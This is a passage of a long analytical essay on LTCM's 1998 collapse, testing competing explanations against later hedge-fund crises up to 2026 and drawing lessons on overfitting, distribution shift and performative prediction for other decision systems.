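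Shorter samples could still reveal that the model's assumptions were wrong. *Credit Risk and the Pricing of Japanese Yen Interest Rate Swaps*, which uses data from 1990 to 1996, strongly rejects the common assumption that interest rates and swap spreads are lognormal (that their logarithms follow a bell curve). A careful researcher could have found that flaw before the crisis, but finding it would not have shown how large the worst move would be.

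Ferguson is right that the calm of the mid-1990s was unrepresentative, but his remedy would not have saved the fund. The evidence supports a narrower version of the view that LTCM had fitted its estimates to a calm period, which is that it gave too little weight to crises its partners knew about. The evidence also fits the imitation view, which predicts that old data would show dangers in single trades but not the scale of the joint failure. But it supports that view less than it seems to, because several of the trades have no 1987 data in which a joint failure could have appeared.

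### How little four good years prove

The explanations also differ on where the profits of 1994 to 1997 came from. Jorion's argument implies that LTCM was earning a premium for bearing the risk of rare losses and mistook it for a reward for skill. The partners thought they had found real bargains. According to the imitation explanation, some of the profit came from other firms buying the same assets and would reverse when those firms sold. The argument about size is compatible with any of these accounts.

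LTCM's returns could not settle the matter. Take a strategy that gains 30 percent in a normal year and loses 90 percent in a crisis, with a probability p of a crisis each year. Its long-run growth rate is

growth = (1 − p) × log(1.3) + p × log(0.1)

If a strategy gains 30 percent in a good year and loses 90 percent in a crisis year, its long-run growth rate is zero when the chance of a crisis is about 10 percent a year. Nine good years turn $1 into $10.60, and the crisis then leaves $1.06. The average yearly return is still 18 percent (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 90), so the strategy can look excellent while earning a long-term investor almost nothing.

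If the chance of a crisis is 10 percent each year, four years pass without one about two times in three (0.9⁴ = 0.66). This example is close to the history of LTCM, whose investors earned roughly 30 percent a year after fees and then lost more than 90 percent.

Suppose an investor begins with even odds between this strategy and a manager so skilled that crises never hurt the fund. After four good years, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the crisis-prone strategy from 50 percent to

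0.66 / (0.66 + 1) ≈ 40 percent

Bringing it down to 5 percent would take 28 good years. Monthly returns do not help much, because although they give 48 observations instead of four and make the volatility estimate look precise, they cover the same four years in which a crisis could have occurred.

Ferguson's longer sample has the same problem. One crisis in eleven years gives an estimated frequency of 9 percent a year, but the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 41 percent. The strategy in the example is excellent if the true frequency is at the bottom of that range, but it wipes out its investors within a few years if the frequency is at the top.

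### Five strategies on paper

Studying the trades is a better way to find the source of such profits than studying the fund. Duarte and colleagues simulated five kinds of fixed-income arbitrage (trading in bonds and related contracts) by applying fixed rules to past prices. This avoided a bias in hedge-fund databases, which often leave out funds that failed. They deducted trading costs and gave each strategy enough capital to hold its volatility at 10 percent a year.

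- **Swap spreads.** Each month the strategy compares the swap spread with the current gap between Libor and the repo rate. If they differ by more than 10 basis points, it bets that they will converge.
- **Yield curve.** A model fitted to one-year and ten-year swap rates predicts the rates in between. The strategy trades any rate that is more than 10 basis points away from its prediction.
- **Mortgages.** The strategy buys mortgage-backed bonds and uses swaps to hedge against changes in interest rates.
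- **Volatility.** It sells options that pay out if interest rates rise above a set level, and hedges them with futures.
- **Capital structure.** It compares the price of insurance against a company's default with a price calculated from the company's shares and debts.

They then asked how much of each strategy's return an investor could have earned from ordinary shares and bonds with similar risks. They regressed the monthly returns on ten factors, including the stock market, bank shares, Treasuries and corporate bonds:

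return = α + β₁F₁ + … + β₁₀F₁₀ + error

Each F is the return on one factor, and each β is the strategy's exposure to that factor. α (alpha) is the return that those exposures do not explain. Skewness indicates whether a strategy's extreme gains or extreme losses are larger. It is negative when the losses are larger, as with a strategy that resembles selling insurance.

| Strategy | Period | Monthly return above interest | Skewness | Monthly alpha before fees | Monthly alpha after fees |
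|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap spreads | 1988–2004 | 0.41% | −0.1 | 0.08% | −0.09% |
| Yield curve | 1988–2004 | 0.52% | 1.0 | 0.60% | 0.34% |
| Mortgages | 1996–2004 | 0.41% | 0.1 | 0.48% | 0.27% |
| Volatility | 1989–2004 | 0.58% | −0.9 | 0.31% | 0.08% |
| Capital structure | 2001–2004 | 0.71% | 2.6 | 0.96% | 0.68% |

All five strategies made money on average, but only the yield-curve and capital-structure alphas are clearly different from zero before fees. A combination of the three strategies that need complicated models (yield curve, mortgages and capital structure) earned an alpha of 0.53 percent a month, or 0.28 percent after typical hedge-fund fees. Both figures are statistically significant. Duarte and colleagues interpret this as a reward for expertise.

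Only volatility selling resembled selling insurance. Its worst month was a loss of 9.6 percent and its best was a gain of 6.7 percent. The swap trade's returns were nearly symmetrical, but its profits were payment for market risk, since it tended to lose money when shares and corporate bonds fell.

These two strategies, which showed little or no evidence of skill, resemble the trades that caused nearly two-thirds of LTCM's losses. The volatility trades are only loosely similar, because LTCM sold options on shares, not interest rates. Bets on gaps between yields at different maturities, where the study found the clearest evidence of skill, caused only 5 percent of LTCM's losses.

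Other research also treats part of the profit as payment for risk. *Demand–Supply Imbalance Risk and Long-Term Swap Spreads* (Hanson, Malkhozov and Venter, 2022) finds that arbitrageurs earn a premium for the risk that swap spreads will widen temporarily. Its estimates use data from after 2009, when dealers faced tighter limits, so the premium may have been much smaller in LTCM's time. *The Market Price of Credit Risk* (Liu, Longstaff and Mandell, 2002) finds that the reward for bearing credit risk in swaps was positive on average but negative for much of the 1990s. LTCM therefore probably did not earn a steady premium for bearing risk on its swaps before the collapse.

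Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern among hedge funds from 1994 to 2011. Funds that did worse when noise rose earned higher average returns, and more of them closed in 2008.

### What the simulations leave out

The study's data include 1998 but begin after the 1987 crash, and the capital-structure results cover only 48 months. In May 2005, just after the sample ended, many funds were selling insurance against a default by General Motors and shorting its shares as a hedge. A downgrade of the company's debt raised the price of the insurance, and at about the same time an investor's offer to buy shares raised the share price, so the funds lost on both positions. Four years without such a loss are no better evidence of safety here than they were for LTCM.

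Duarte and colleagues argue that their alphas are not merely payment for a disaster that has yet to happen, because their regression already allows for bank shares and corporate bonds, which would suffer in the same disaster. This argument works for a general financial crisis, but less well for one that falls mainly on arbitrageurs, such as a wave of forced sales by funds with the same positions.

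Real funds also did worse in bad months than the simulated ones. Two indexes of fixed-income arbitrage funds had skewness of about −3 from 1994 to 2004, which looks much like the skewness of returns from selling insurance. The study attributes some of the difference between real and simulated funds to changes in leverage and biases in the indexes. Forced selling could also explain some of it.

The simulated ten-year swap trade needed $15.80 of capital for every $100 of swaps to keep volatility at 10 percent. In MacKenzie's example, LTCM used only $2 to $2.50, which made it roughly six to eight times as leveraged.

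| Capital per $100 of swaps | Average yearly return above interest | Worst month |
|---|---|---|
| $15.80 (simulation) | 4% | −11% |
| $2.50 | 24% | −68% |
| $2.00 | 30% | −85% |

With LTCM's capital, a simple trading rule with no measurable alpha would have earned returns like those that made the fund famous, but it would also have lost most of the money behind the trade in a single month. LTCM could justify holding less capital for each trade because it held many others, but this protected the fund only if the trades didn't lose money at the same time.

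This comparison favours funding and size as explanations for the collapse. The swap trade made money over sixteen years that included 1998, as the partners would have expected, but only for a trader with enough capital to stay in it. The comparison gives less support to the idea that all of LTCM's profits were a disguised insurance premium, although that description fits the options well. The simulations cannot test the imitation view, because they assume the trader is too small to move prices and can always sell at the quoted price, less a normal trading cost.

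## Later hedge-fund losses as tests of the four views

Later crises supply some of the evidence that the simulated trades could not, and they show how Meriwether's next firm did with less debt. The four views lead to different expectations:

- If LTCM failed because it fitted its estimates to a calm period, a firm with 1998 in its data should do better in the next crisis.
- If imitators caused the losses, funds with the same positions should lose together even when the wider market is calm, and a panic should do less harm when few funds hold the trades.
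- If the funding failed, prices should recover once the forced sales end, and funds that can wait should get most of their money back.
- If the positions were too large, a fund with smaller ones should survive price moves that would have ruined LTCM.

### September 2001

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 closed the New York stock market for the rest of the week. In the five days after it reopened, the S&P 500 fell almost 12 percent, and the VIX rose to nearly 44, about where it had stood at the end of August 1998. Yet JWM Partners, which held trades similar to LTCM's, roughly broke even, as MacKenzie reports. If panic alone had caused LTCM's losses, those trades should have lost heavily again.

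The result supports the imitation and size views equally, since either fewer copied positions or JWM's lower leverage could explain it. The Federal Reserve also acted faster than in 1998. It lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September and cut interest rates before the stock market reopened, which may have limited leveraged funds' losses. One fund's result in one month is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

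### August 2007

On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007, many funds that used computers to choose shares lost large sums together, although the S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days. These funds owned some shares and shorted others of about equal value, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better:

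wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R̄) / N

Here wᵢ is the amount of share i that the strategy holds (negative for a short position), Rᵢ is that share's return on the previous day, R̄ is the average return and N is the number of shares. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995 but only 0.13 percent in 2007. Khandani and Lo thought that competition had reduced the profit and that funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up.

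| Date | $1 owned and $1 shorted per $1 of capital | $4 owned and $4 shorted per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| 8 August | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| 9 August | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| 10 August | +5.9% | +23.7% |

At the higher leverage, a fund that closed its positions on the Thursday evening lost 25 percent, while one that kept them until Friday evening lost about 7 percent. Goldman Sachs had enough money to wait. After one of its funds lost about 30 percent in a week, the bank and several outside investors put in $3 billion of new money.

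Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls, and pushed prices against every other fund with similar holdings. They inferred this from simulated returns, so who sold first, and why, remains a guess. But the pattern is hard to explain any other way. A general panic would have hit the stock index first, and bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day.

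This episode is the best evidence of any for the imitation view. It also supports the funding view, since prices recovered almost at once and the funds that could wait lost much less. After August 1998, by contrast, LTCM's spreads kept widening for weeks and had still not returned to normal by late 1999.

### JWM Partners, 2007–09

JWM Partners opened with $250 million and several former LTCM partners, including Haghani, Hilibrand, Leahy and Rosenfeld. The firm said it used LTCM's approach with stricter risk management, and its reported leverage was 15:1, compared with 27:1 at LTCM in early 1998. Its flagship bond fund lost 31 percent in the first quarter of 2008. Its main fund lost 44 percent between September 2007 and February 2009, the same share of capital that LTCM had lost in August 1998 alone. News that the fund would close came in July 2009.

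JWM's loss of 44 percent of its capital, at leverage of 15:1, was roughly 2.9 percent of its assets. LTCM lost about $4.5 billion in 1998 on assets of $125 billion, or 3.6 percent. The two funds therefore lost similar amounts per dollar of assets, and most of the difference in the share of capital they lost came from borrowing. At LTCM's leverage of 27:1, JWM would have lost nearly 80 percent of its capital. These figures assume that JWM's leverage stayed constant, which it probably did not.

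The size view was right that less borrowing would prevent a collapse. JWM needed no rescue, and its lenders did not have to take over its positions. But the size view also implies that a fund with smaller positions can wait for prices to recover, and JWM could not wait long enough. While the main pressure on LTCM came from its lenders, at JWM it seems to have come from investors, who withdrew money as the losses grew, much as Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts.

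JWM's 44 percent loss weakens the case that better data would have saved LTCM. JWM's partners had lived through 1998 and could include it in every estimate, but they still lost heavily in a crisis that was longer and deeper than that of 1998.

### Treasury trades in 2020 and 2025

By 2020 hedge funds were trading small gaps in the prices of government bonds on a far larger scale than LTCM had. In the basis trade, a fund buys a Treasury bond with money borrowed through repo and sells a futures contract, a promise to deliver such a bond on a fixed date at a price agreed now. The futures price is often slightly higher than the cost of buying the bond and financing it until delivery, and the fund keeps the difference if it holds both sides until then. If the difference is 0.1 percent of the bond's price over three months, and the haircut and futures margin together require capital equal to 2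 percent of the price, the fund earns 5 percent on that capital in the quarter.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, investors first bought Treasuries, as in any flight to quality, and then sold them to raise cash. The ten-year yield rose from 0.54 percent on 9 March to 1.18 percent on 18 March. Bonds fell relative to futures, so hedge funds in the basis trade lost money. A panic like the one in 1998 would have raised the price of the bonds these funds owned.

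Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2021), in *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility*, studied the confidential reports that funds send to regulators. The funds' total Treasury positions, long and short combined, had doubled in two years to $2.4 trillion. In March 2020 the average fund that traded Treasuries lost 7 percent and cut its positions by almost a fifth. Yet lenders barely changed their haircuts or the amounts they lent. The funds sold mainly to build up cash as a precaution, and those whose investors could withdraw sooner did this more.

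This counts against the version of the funding view in which lenders stop financing a sound trade, because fear of withdrawals was enough to make funds sell even while their lenders kept financing them. The imitation view gets some support, since many funds held the same trade and cut it together, but foreign central banks and mutual funds also sold heavily. The Fed then bought about $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks, so nobody knows whether prices would have recovered without those purchases.

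The swap-spread trade was tested in April 2025. Swap spreads had been negative for years, and many funds expected them to rise towards zero because regulators were likely to relax the capital rules for banks that hold Treasuries. The funds bought Treasuries and paid the fixed rate on swaps, as in MacKenzie's example. After the American government announced broad tariffs on 2 April, spreads fell further, and the 30-year swap rate dropped to more than 90 basis points below the Treasury yield. Roberto Perli, who manages the Fed's securities holdings, said in a speech that May that funds had closed swap-spread positions while the basis trade had stayed largely in place. Markets calmed after the government postponed most of the tariffs on 9 April, and this time the Fed did not have to buy bonds.

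A basis trade pays out within months, while a 30-year swap spread can stay negative for as long as the bond lasts. Liu and Longstaff's model justifies a larger position in a gap that is about to close. The funding view therefore works better for the basis trade than for swap spreads.

Funds have not retreated from swap spreads since. The Bank for International Settlements puts the bond side of the trade at $631 billion, more than a hundred times the size of MacKenzie's example. If those bonds had about ten years to run, the funds would gain or lose roughly $440 million for each basis point the spread moved. A move of ten basis points against them would lose them $4.4 billion, almost as much as LTCM lost in 1998. If their capital equaled 2 percent of the bond position, that loss would wipe out about a third of it.

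### The sale of Situational Awareness's shares in July 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024, after publishing a 165-page essay that predicted rapid progress in AI. The fund bought shares in companies that supply AI developers, such as memory-chip makers and data-centre operators, and shorted software companies that it expected AI to displace. On 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had returned 439 percent after fees in the first half of the year. He added that this seemed a good time to put in more money, according to Brown (2026) in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*.

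The fund's holdings were already falling. In July, the memory-chip maker SanDisk fell 47 percent, its rival Micron fell 29 percent, and the data-centre company Nebius and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy each fell just over 30 percent, according to Zhao (赵) in *“AI股神”崩盘记*, a Chinese account based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reconstruction. The software shares that the fund had shorted rose. The fund's banks demanded more collateral, and in the last week of July it sold shares to pay them.

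Other traders noticed. Banks that lend to hedge funds send clients daily summaries of what funds as a group are buying and selling, and Zhao reports that these showed someone cutting leveraged technology positions. Short sellers then bet against shares the fund was known to own. On 29 July the fund tried to sell part of its $5 billion stake in Anthropic, another AI developer, at a 10 percent discount with a 12-hour deadline.

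It dropped that sale after reaching a deal with Citadel, a much larger hedge fund run by Ken Griffin, about 20 minutes before the stock market opened on 30 July. Citadel paid more than 10 percent below the market price, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. It bought only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the day, Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*. Some later reports less precisely described the deal as a sale of every listed share the fund owned.

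In a letter that Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67 percent in July but was still up 80 percent for the year. The figures are consistent, since a gain of 439 percent turns $1 into $5.39 and a loss of 67 percent then leaves $1.78. An investor who joined on 1 July, however, had 33 cents left of each dollar at the end of the month.

### How much the fund had borrowed

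Reports of the fund's size differ, partly because its assets are sometimes confused with its investors' capital. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, an agency report, reports that its assets fell from $45 billion at the start of July to about $10 billion. Roytburg calls the same $45 billion "capital", while Zuckerman and colleagues say only that the fund managed well over $20 billion. According to most accounts, it had borrowed $3 or more for each dollar of its own, at least at times, giving it a leverage ratio of 4:1 or higher.

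These numbers cannot all describe the whole fund. If $45 billion was everything it owned and the ratio was 4:1, its capital was about $11 billion. A 67 percent loss would have left less than $4 billion, which is less than its stake in Anthropic. If $45 billion was capital, a 67 percent loss would have left $15 billion, the top of Zhao's range. If only $10 billion was left, the fund had started July with about $30 billion, assuming nobody added or withdrew money.

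Capital of $30–45 billion is therefore the better reading, but it makes a ratio of 4:1 for the whole fund unlikely, because total positions would then have been $120–180 billion. The fund's regulatory filing for the end of June shows $5.7 billion of SanDisk and $5.6 billion of Micron, together 56 percent of the disclosed holdings, which implies a disclosed total of about $20 billion. The filing leaves out foreign shares, short positions and many derivatives, but these would have to come to about $100–160 billion to fill the gap.

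The loss suggests a lower ratio. Many of the main holdings fell by about 30 percent that month, so a 67 percent loss implies an average exposure of a little over twice the fund's capital. This estimate is rough because the fund was selling throughout the last week and also lost on its short positions. The banks' terms of three or four to one may have applied only to the shares they financed.

Even a ratio of 2:1 makes such a portfolio very risky. If the shares had annual volatility of 50 percent, as Brown assumes, the fund's volatility would have been about 100 percent, seven times what LTCM's model implied for its own capital. Situational Awareness therefore took much more risk as measured by economic leverage, although LTCM had far higher balance-sheet leverage.

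### Kelly, conviction and the 439 percent

Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, argues that the fund's 439 percent gain in the first half of the year was a warning. He assumes a very generous expected return of 40 percent a year above interest, with volatility of 50 percent. The Kelly formula then gives a best position of 0.40/0.50², or 1.6 times capital. At that size, wealth typically grows by 17 percent in half a year, and a gain as large as the fund's would happen less than once in a century. Brown concludes that the fund had been lucky and had probably bet too much.

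His assumptions also show how the odds change with the size of the position.

| Position, as a multiple of capital | Typical result over six months | Chance of gaining 439% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | +17% | 0.4% |
| 2 | +16% | 1.5% |
| 3 | +4% | 6% |
| 4 | −18% | 9% |

A return of 439 percent is about 25 times as likely at a multiple of 4 as at 1.6, although a fund that kept its position at 4 would usually lose money. An investor who thought the two multiples equally likely in January should have been about 96 percent sure of the larger by July. So Brown's inference is sound if his assumptions hold.

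The table also shows a weakness in Brown's case. The July loss suggests that the fund's position was twice its capital, which would have been only slightly above the Kelly size and would have reduced growth very little. On Brown's own numbers, the fund overbet badly only if the reports of 4:1 apply to the whole portfolio. His 40 percent expected return was also an assumption, and a Kelly investor who expected 10 percent would have held a position of only 0.4 times capital. Memory-chip shares had also just had an exceptional run. The main South Korean index, which Samsung and SK Hynix dominate, more than doubled in the year to 22 June, so some of the luck came from the shares rather than the borrowing.

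The Free Press (2026) quotes the lesson AQR's Cliff Asness drew: "You never go full Kelly". The article explains "full Kelly" as chasing the highest possible return with no regard for risk. This misdescribes Kelly's proposal, since his formula limits risk. With Brown's numbers, a fund at 4:1 would have held two and a half times the full Kelly amount.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blames conviction. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) summarises his argument that fund managers treat conviction as a virtue, even though it leads to the concentration and leverage that turn a bad month into ruin. This describes Situational Awareness well, since nearly all its positions followed from one forecast, but it describes LTCM less well because the partners were confident in their risk estimates rather than in a single forecast.

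In Kelly's terms, Damodaran's error is overestimating expected return, and LTCM's was underestimating volatility. Underestimating volatility is more dangerous because the formula squares volatility, and it is probably harder for an outsider to notice because it makes a fund look cautious.

### How far the comparison with LTCM holds

The last week of July 2026 closely resembles September 1998. Lenders asked for more collateral, the fund's sales lowered the price of what it still held, and rivals who had guessed its positions traded against it. Aschenbrenner called this "essentially similar to a bank run", the comparison Meriwether had made. Like LTCM's partners, he had an interest in blaming other traders, but some independent evidence supports him. Zuckerman and colleagues report that shares in the fund's portfolio rose on the Thursday, after news of its sales came out. The funding view predicts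 that prices recover once a forced seller has gone, though short sellers buying back shares to take profits could have caused some of the rise.

The lenders had also become less careful in the same way. NDTV reports that some banks offered the fund four to five times its capital. Barclays turned the fund away because so much of its money was in one sector, which shows that a bank could see the danger if it checked.

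Imitation played a larger part than in most share-price falls. Investors studied the fund's regulatory filings to copy its purchases, according to The Free Press, while LTCM's rivals had to guess much more about its positions. Brown adds that South Koreans had borrowed a record 38 trillion won ($26.4 billion) by June to buy shares, much of it for the same memory-chip companies, and that many of them faced margin calls in the same week. MacKenzie's kind of price test does not help much here, because forced sales and a general loss of faith in AI would each explain why the fund's holdings fell while its shorts rose. A loss of faith in AI is bad for chip makers and good for the software firms that AI was supposed to replace.

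The main difference is that LTCM mostly traded hedged price gaps, while Situational Awareness needed AI-related shares to keep rising. Its short positions did not offset that risk, because they would lose money in the same circumstances. A share that falls 47 percent has no maturity date or close substitute to pull its price back up, so a lower price alone does not make it a better bargain.

The partners' defence of LTCM is therefore hard to apply here. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award notice in Risk.net, says that Citadel sold the positions at a profit, but a buyer who gets a discount of more than 10 percent can profit even if prices do not move. AI-related shares then fell again in October, when Nebius lost 35 percent and the data-centre company IREN 41 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026). A fund that had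 kept its leveraged positions through July might well have faced the same demands for collateral three months later.

The statistical view gets the least support from this case. The fund's record covered only two years of a boom, an even shorter sample than LTCM's, but Aschenbrenner was acting on a forecast, not a pattern in old prices. If anyone fitted a rule to those two years, it was probably the investors and banks who took the returns as proof of skill.

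The sale was also much easier than LTCM's rescue because listed shares can pass to one buyer in a day, while LTCM had thousands of private contracts with dozens of firms. Brown saw no contagion afterwards, though NDTV reports that the fund's sales had unsettled markets around the world in the days before. Brown also points out that the Anthropic stake survived because banks would not lend against private shares and so could not seize them. That is mostly right, but the fund had come within hours of selling part of the stake to pay debts on other positions.

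Unlike LTCM's partners, Aschenbrenner kept control of his fund. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter as a whole and was up 88.5 percent for the year to September. These figures imply a gain of about 6 percent in August and September. By the end of September the fund had bought AI-related shares again, including more than $440 million of shares in the data-centre company SharonAI, which fell 58 percent in October. It also held call options, on which a buyer can lose no more than the price paid. The filing does not show whether the fund still held any of these shares or options when prices fell.

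In July Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would not use borrowed money for its listed shares. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that by November he was talking to banks about borrowing again and looking for a chief risk officer.

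## What carries over to other decision systems

LTCM, the computer-driven share funds of 2007 and Situational Awareness lost money for somewhat different reasons. "Do not fit a strategy to one market regime" is therefore too loose a lesson for the insurers, hospitals and power companies that also make decisions with rules fitted to past data. Such a rule can fail in four ways:

- It fits accidents of the sample, and there was never a real pattern.
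- The pattern is real, but the sample lacks a condition that occurs later, such as a panic.
- The process behind the data changes after the sample ends.
- People's use of the rule changes the process.

More data helps reduce errors caused by noise. A longer history helps when the data lacks a condition that has occurred before. Neither helps much once the process that generates the data has changed. If using the decision rule causes that change, the rule's success makes the problem worse by attracting more users.

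### Fitting noise

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading rule would have done on past prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best backtest will look if a researcher tries N independent rules and none of them has any value. With y years of data, the estimated Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. The best of the N estimates will on average be about

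[0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y

where e is 2.718 and Z⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For ten rules and one year of data, this gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
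| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 2.62 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

A rule with only seven on-off settings has 128 versions, so even a simple model can produce an impressive but meaningless result. Testing the best version on data kept out of the search helps less than it seems to, because a researcher can keep trying rules until one passes that test too. Bailey and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can judge a backtest without knowing how many others the researcher ran.

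They also generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best one. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1 percent. If all 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would give an expected best ratio of about 1.9. It would give 1.27 for roughly 100 independent rules, a plausible effective number because many of the 8,800 differed only slightly.

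Overfitting does more harm when prices tend to return to a long-run level. In simulations of such prices, Bailey and colleagues found that the trading rules with the best past results did worst afterwards. A convergence trade has a similar danger, since a gap that has just closed makes the trade's past returns look good but leaves little more to earn.

LTCM is a weak example of fitting noise. Its partners did not choose their trades by searching thousands of backtests, and Meriwether wanted a reason for each price gap. Luck is also a poor explanation for the early record. It would take roughly 800,000 funds without skill for the best one to reach a Sharpe ratio of 3 over 31 months. By July 1998, LTCM's ratio over its whole life had fallen to 1.4, which the best of about 400 such funds would match. But both figures assume normally distributed returns, so they do not rule out that LTCM was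 in effect selling insurance.

### Missing conditions and changed processes

When new conditions differ from those in the sample, a simple inequality limits how much worse a rule can do:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + d + c

Here d is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of situations, and c is the share of new situations in which the right answer has changed. The argument has two steps:

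1. Suppose that the right answers stay the same and only the frequency of each situation changes. In the worst case, the rule fails in every situation that has become more common. Those situations have gained a total probability of d, so the error rate rises by at most d.
2. Now let some right answers change as well. This can add errors only in the situations affected, which make up a share c of the total.

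Suppose a rule is wrong 5 percent of the time in a sample where 1 percent of days are turbulent. If 20 percent of later days are turbulent, that share has risen by 19 percentage points (d), and the error rate could reach 24 percent. A rule that always fails on turbulent days would reach 23 percent. If the right answer has also changed in 10 percent of situations, the limit rises to 34 percent.

For a fund, the size of the errors matters as well as their number. If M is the difference between the best and worst possible results, the average result can fall by at most M × d. The insurance-like trade described earlier earns 1 in a normal month and loses 30 in a bad one, so M is 31. If the sample contains no bad months and the true frequency is one in a hundred, the true average is 0.31 lower than the sample average, which is exactly M × d. Borrowing multiplies M, so a small change in probabilities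 can ruin a heavily indebted investor even if it would do little harm to one without debt.

The inequality is hard to use in practice because nobody can measure d or c from the old sample alone. It also does not distinguish between a condition missing from the sample and a change in the process, because in both cases the sample differs from the data the rule is later applied to. Telling them apart requires knowing whether older data contained the condition.

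LTCM's index options are a good example of a condition missing from the sample, because the fund judged their prices against a few calm years with nothing like the volatility of Japan in 1990–91. There is weaker evidence that the underlying process changed, since correlations among yield spreads were back to normal by late October. Swap spreads are a clearer case of such a change, because they turned negative after 2008 and stayed there, which no sample from before 1998 could have shown, however long it was.

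### When the rule changes the process

Robert Lucas, an American economist, described this problem for government policy in 1976. He argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expect:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

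If people have long expected 2 percent inflation, the data will show unemployment of 5 percent instead of 6 in years with 4 percent inflation. A government that then aims for 4 percent inflation every year gets lower unemployment at first. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 percent while inflation stays at 4.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a similar idea for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The usual response to a model that has gone out of date is to fit it again to recent data, but the recent data partly reflect the old model. Write L(θ, φ) for the average loss of model θ on the data that arise when people use model φ. Repeated refitting may settle on a stable model S, which is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

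L(S, S) ≤ L(θ, S) for every model θ

An optimal model O also takes into account how each alternative would change the data:

L(O, O) ≤ L(θ, θ) for every model θ

Substituting S for θ in the second line gives L(O, O) ≤ L(S, S), so a stable model is never better than the optimal one and may be worse.

A made-up example shows how this might work for convergence traders. Suppose a spread has a volatility of 15 basis points a year when nobody trades it, traders hold 150/σ units when they estimate its volatility at σ, and each unit they hold lowers its volatility in calm markets by 0.3 basis points.

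1. Traders estimate volatility at 15 from old data and hold 10 units. Their trading lowers volatility to 12.
2. They fit the model to the new data and hold 12.5 units, which lowers volatility to 11.25.

If they keep refitting, volatility settles at about 10.9 and positions at about 13.8 units. The estimate is then perfectly accurate in calm markets. But if everyone has to sell at once, and each sale pushes the price down by the same amount, the total loss grows with the square of the positions. The loss at 13.8 units is 90 percent larger than at 10 units, while the estimated risk has fallen by more than a quarter.

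*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that under some conditions, repeated refitting converges to the decision with the greatest loss. Suppose a trader's own purchases create an average profit of 0.6x on each of x units, and holding them costs x²/2. With 10 units, the trader earns 60, pays 50 and keeps 10. But a trader who treats the profit of 6 per unit as fixed will calculate that 6 units are best. Buying 6 lowers the profit to 3.6 per unit, so the next calculation gives 3.6 units, and the position keeps shrinking toward zero, where there is no profit.

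LTCM's collapse is fairly good but incomplete evidence of feedback, because researchers cannot use the price data to separate the effects of imitators' sales from those of the fund's own distress. The losses at quant funds in August 2007 are better evidence.

### Why efficiency can produce fragility

A design can become fragile even if its makers have good data and nobody copies it. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a 1999 paper by the physicist Carlson and the control engineer Doyle, introduced a general model of this problem. The model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on a square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

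If the owner plants at random, fires stay small until trees cover roughly 59 percent of the squares. Beyond that, one connected cluster spreads across the forest, and planting more trees soon lowers the yield. An owner who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, placing each where it raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 90 percent.

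A simpler forest makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose that it has a northern and a southern half of 500 hectares each, and that 99 percent of sparks land in the north. The owner can afford to divide the whole forest into 22 blocks, and a spark burns exactly one block. With n blocks in the north and s in the south, the expected loss in hectares is

0.99 × 500/n + 0.01 × 500/s

An extra block saves the same amount in both halves when 0.99/n² equals 0.01/s², so the number of blocks in each half should be proportional to the square root of that half's chance of a spark. That gives about 20 blocks in the north and two in the south.

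| Blocks, north and south | Expected loss if 99% of sparks land in the north | Expected loss if sparks land evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 2 | 27 hectares | 138 hectares |
| 17 and 5 | 30 hectares | 65 hectares |
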